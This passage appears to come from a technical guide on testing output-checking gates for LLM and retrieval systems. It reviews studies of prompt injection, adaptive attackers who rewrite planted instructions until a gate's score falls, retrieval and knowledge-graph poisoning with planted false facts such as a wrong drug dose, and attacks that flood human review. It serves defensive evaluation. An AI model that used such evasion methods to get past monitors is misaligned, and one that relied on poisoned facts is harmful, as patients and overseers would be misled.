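On its own, the gate prevented about 40% of the successful attacks at a threshold of 0.50 and about 63% at 0.35. The lower threshold also dropped about twelve times as many harmless pages. These pages contained instructions for human readers, as most medicine leaflets do.

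The estimates for harmless pages are rough. The 2.2% rate comes from 4 of 186 pages, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. The pages were also not independent, because they all came from eight templates. The jump to 27.4% could mean that pages from two or three templates crossed the threshold together.

The losses didn't show up on ordinary questions. With the gate alone, about 89% of answers addressed the question at both thresholds. A team that tested only ordinary questions would have seen no reason to prefer 0.50, so the benign test set also needs harmless cases that look suspicious.

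Attack success also depends on the model behind the gate. Without defences, attack success rose from 27.9% to 57.4% when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of an 8-billion-parameter one. With the gate as the only defence, set at 0.35, it was still 21.6%. A team that upgrades the model should repeat the attack test, even if the gate stays the same.

Ghadamyari and Habibi also tested an adaptive attacker. A language model was given the gate's score and the system's answer after each attempt, and could rewrite the planted instruction up to eight times on each of 200 pages. The final version of every page scored below 0.35, so the instruction score would have caught none of them at either threshold. Yet only 3.5% of the attacks succeeded against the gate and the other defences, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions. Rewrites usually failed once they no longer addressed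 the AI.

Without the gate, 6.5% of the rewritten attacks succeeded (13, compared with 7 with the gate). The difference may be due to chance, since the gate no longer recognised the pages. The attacks failed mainly because it is hard to write an instruction that looks harmless and still works. Planting a fact avoids this difficulty. "The adult dose is 100 mg once a day" contains no instructions for an AI, and a model that relies on the page may well repeat it.

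A second experiment used pages written to mislead instead of pages containing instructions. For each of 200 questions, the pool held 10 genuine passages and 20 fake ones, and the model answered from the 10 that ranked highest. Accuracy fell from 84% with a clean pool to 28% with the fake passages included. When the gate filtered only the top 10, it left an average of 0.8 passages per question, and accuracy was 23%, no better than without the gate. When it filtered the whole pool before the top 10 were selected, genuine passages could replace the ones it removed, and accuracy recovered to 83%.

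An edit gate can have the same problem. An editor that deletes a poisoned claim still needs a good source for the replacement. If the hospital's system removes every suspicious passage and no passages remain, the editor can only guess or refuse.

### Components that rewrite text

Rewriting text can make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. In the retrieval study, some attackers hid their instructions with invisible characters, but these also garbled the instructions for the model, and only 1 of 109 such attacks worked. After the defence removed the invisible characters, 35 of 109 worked. The designer should therefore run the checker on the text both before and after any cleaning step.

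In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two "firewalls" for AI agents. The sanitiser is a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, to remove planted instructions before the agent reads it. The minimiser strips unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to a tool. Neither edits the agent's final answer. The table gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks.

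| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimiser | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The sanitiser stopped every attack but lowered benign task success by about nine points. Because attacks are usually rare, this loss can outweigh the benefit. If attackers target 0.5% of tasks, the sanitiser is worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least about 30 times as harmful as a failed task. That may be true of an agent that makes payments but not of one that summarises articles. The nine-point loss is also uncertain, because the two success rates being compared each have a margin of error of more than five points. On τ-bench, another benchmark, benign success rose from 51.7% to 59.1%.

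Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported no false positives. They also examined nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the sanitiser in at least two of three runs. They attributed seven failures to the agent and two to the sanitiser, which had deleted content the tasks required. Those two deletions are false corrections, so the count of zero was too low. Random mistakes by the agent also do not explain an overall loss well, because the undefended agent should make them just as often.

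The attack success rate of zero was no more reliable. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the researchers tried the standard attacks first, then more deceptive ones if those failed, and finally a model that revised its attack up to ten times based on how the defence responded. The sanitiser stopped all of the standard attacks, but the full sequence succeeded 30% of the time.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) described an earlier system, an "Inspector" that intercepts each message between agents and corrects any errors it finds. They tested it on teams of agents, many of them running on GPT-3.5, that wrote short programs. In one team, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when the researchers made the coding agent faulty, and the Inspector brought it back to 74.4%. When they inserted errors into the messages instead, the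 Inspector raised accuracy from 40.9% to 67.7%.

With no faulty agent, accuracy was 76.4% with the Inspector and 76.2% without it. This suggests the Inspector did little net harm, but the main results don't include a count of false corrections. It could have broken some good programs and repaired about as many bad ones.

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes agent teams that can recover from failures. A proxy attached to each agent checks other agents' work against the requirements of their roles. If the work falls short, the proxy sends feedback and asks for a new version rather than correcting the work itself. After repeated failures, the system replaces the agent.

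When attackers tampered with agents' outputs, the proxies detected 56% of the affected agents on one set of programming tasks and 60% on another. Accuracy was 52% on the first set and 44% on the second, compared with 75% and 60% without an attack. A version of the Inspector, combined with an instruction for agents to challenge one another, reached only about 4% on each.

Lee and colleagues report no false alarm rate in their main results, so the detection rates are hard to interpret, because a checker that flags every agent detects every attack. In a test with randomly corrupted outputs, the Inspector combination detected 86% of affected agents and MA-Mesh detected 82%, but the Inspector's accuracy was 47% and MA-Mesh's was 68%. Lee and colleagues explain that the Inspector also flagged outputs that were still usable. MA-Mesh's corrections probably did more good than its false alarms did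 harm, since removing the proxies lowered accuracy on clean web tasks from 60% to 46%.

### Turning the checker against good outputs

An attacker who can't get a false answer past the gate may still be able to make the gate wrongly edit a true one. The most direct way is to tamper with the evidence, as when the hospital's checker relies on the same altered leaflet as the model.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a checker against attackers. The system answered 150 questions about UK building regulations using LightRAG, which retrieves both passages and entries from an automatically built knowledge graph. With five planted passages per question, one attack made the system give the attacker's value on 33 questions. Another attack, aimed at the graph, did so on 22.

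He tested the defences mainly against the graph attack. One defence, a checker, compared each sentence of the finished answer with the passages the answer cited. If the checker couldn't confirm a sentence, the system replaced the answer with advice to consult the original text. This is an edit gate whose editor always writes a cautious reply, so it can withhold a wrong answer but never correct one.

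Every set-up that included this checker refused 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by as much as 74 points. In the main tests, the checker never found a contradiction. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them, and it also failed to confirm many good answers. He concludes that an attack success rate of zero is not evidence of detection unless it is reported with the refusal rate.

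A gate should normally act on contradictions, not on a lack of support, but here that rule would have left every answer in place. One likely reason is that a false answer drawn from a planted passage agrees with the passage it cites. In the other attack, which targeted passages instead of the graph, answers cited nearly all of the planted passages. When five were planted, they made up about 42% of the references.

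The model's tone was little help in spotting wrong answers. Under poisoning, accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points. The model's ratings of its own confidence also became less accurate.

Controlling which documents the system could use worked better. A filter that allowed only passages from documents on an official list caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy in the main set-up, although a variant that searched the knowledge graph differently lost 32 points. The filter doesn't check content, so it also excluded passages from a genuine amendment that wasn't on the list. None of the defences inspected the descriptions in the graph, so the amendment's wording still reached the model through them, and planted text could too.

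The text under review can also influence a checker that is a language model. Ghadamyari and Habibi tried a large model as the checker and found that 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages repeated a string from the planted instructions. This shows that the attacker's text affected those replies, though not that the model obeyed the instructions. The designer should accept only a verdict in a fixed format and never pass the checker's free text to the editor as a trusted instruction.

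Attackers can also target human review. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attacks still pushed 66 to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below a review threshold of 0.85, which could overwhelm the reviewers.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists can review 50 answers a day and normally receive 30. If an attacker adds 100 requests a day and 80 of them need review, the backlog grows by 60 answers a day. Releasing unreviewed answers after a delay would let tampered doses through, while holding them all would keep patients waiting. Limiting how many review cases one source can create would help, as would a separate queue for urgent answers.

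### Exact checks

Some checks don't need a graded score. Deep and colleagues tested a filter, written in ordinary code, that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's system prompt. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000. With every defence except the filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but never more than a small fragment.

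A reply scores 1 if it contains a listed string and 0 if it doesn't, so every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same result. An attacker can't lower the score gradually, and persuasive wording doesn't affect a string comparison. The designer also has to list only the few secrets, whereas an input filter would have to cover every possible way of asking for them.

The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers also measured leaks mainly by searching replies for strings from the prompt. If a reply had paraphrased or encoded a secret, the filter would have passed it and the test would have recorded no leak. The study also didn't measure how many harmless replies the filter blocked. A filter that matches short, common phrases could block many of them, so the minimum match length acts partly as a threshold. Several of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security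 testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

An exact check covers only what the designer can list in advance. The hospital could compare every number followed by "mg" with a table of permitted doses for each drug. That would catch "100 mg" however confidently the model wrote it, but it would miss "take ten tablets". It would also flag an accurate note that a patient had taken 100 mg. The hospital could run this check both before and after the editor, so the gate can't introduce a dose that isn't in the table.

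### A fair test

To measure both kinds of error under attack, a team can test the gate on pairs of tasks:

1. Write each task in a benign version and an attacked version that differ only in the attack.
2. Freeze the threshold, checker, editor and prompts before running any of the test attacks.
3. Decide what the attacker can see, what counts as success and how many attempts each task allows.
4. Run both versions with the gate on and with it off.
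5. Have people judge the final answers without seeing the scores, and count refusals separately.
6. Report both error rates with intervals, counting tasks instead of attempts.

The attack must leave the task possible. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo attacks replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed those tasks, whatever its defence. After they fixed this and loosened some overly strict scoring, the undefended agent's task success under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

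Running the same attacks with and without the gate shows changes in both directions, whereas the total number of successful attacks shows only the net change. When Ghadamyari and Habibi added their gate to the other defences, it stopped 86 attacks that had worked, but 8 attacks that had failed succeeded. Some of the 8 may be random variation. Others may have succeeded because the gate dropped harmless pages, leaving the attacker's page with less competition.

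Freezing the threshold matters as much when testing against attackers as it does with benign data. Conformal guarantees can't replace the attack test, because an attacker can make new outputs differ from the calibration data.

The attacker should try both to get a bad answer past the gate and to make the gate spoil a good one. The second goal requires separate runs in which the model's first answer is right and the attacker tampers with the evidence or the surrounding text. The test should also give the attacker enough attempts. The adaptive attacker in He's study gained nothing against the full defence, but the study used only 72 poisoned questions, so a gain of fewer than five successes would not have been statistically significant.

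In a constructed example, the hospital writes 300 pairs and freezes its threshold at 0.80:

| Test | Outcome counted | Tasks affected | Rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign version | Gate overwrites a right answer | 3 of 300 | 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
| Attacker tries to trigger false corrections, ten attempts | Gate overwrites a right answer | 24 of 300 | 8% (5% to 12%) |
| One fixed attack per task | Patient receives a wrong dose | 36 of 300 | 12% (9% to 16%) |
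| Adaptive attack, ten attempts | Patient receives a wrong dose | 120 of 300 | 40% (35% to 46%) |

Of the 36 wrong doses in the third row, 30 were missed attacks and 6 were failed repairs, so the gate acted on 270 of the 300 fixed attacks. A team that ran only the first and third tests could have accurately advertised a 90% detection rate and a 1% false edit rate, but a persistent attacker still got a wrong dose to the patient in 40% of tasks. If attempts were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once in 72% of tasks. The observed rate is lower because attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

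The intervals apply only to this attacker and this number of attempts. Testing more tasks would narrow them, but they still wouldn't put an upper limit on what a more skilled attacker could do. A plot of the success rate after one, two, five and ten attempts is more informative, because a rate that is still rising at ten means the test stopped too early.

The hospital might lower the threshold until the gate catches the attacks that got through. It would then have to repeat the benign tests and write new attacks, because it used the old ones to choose the new threshold.
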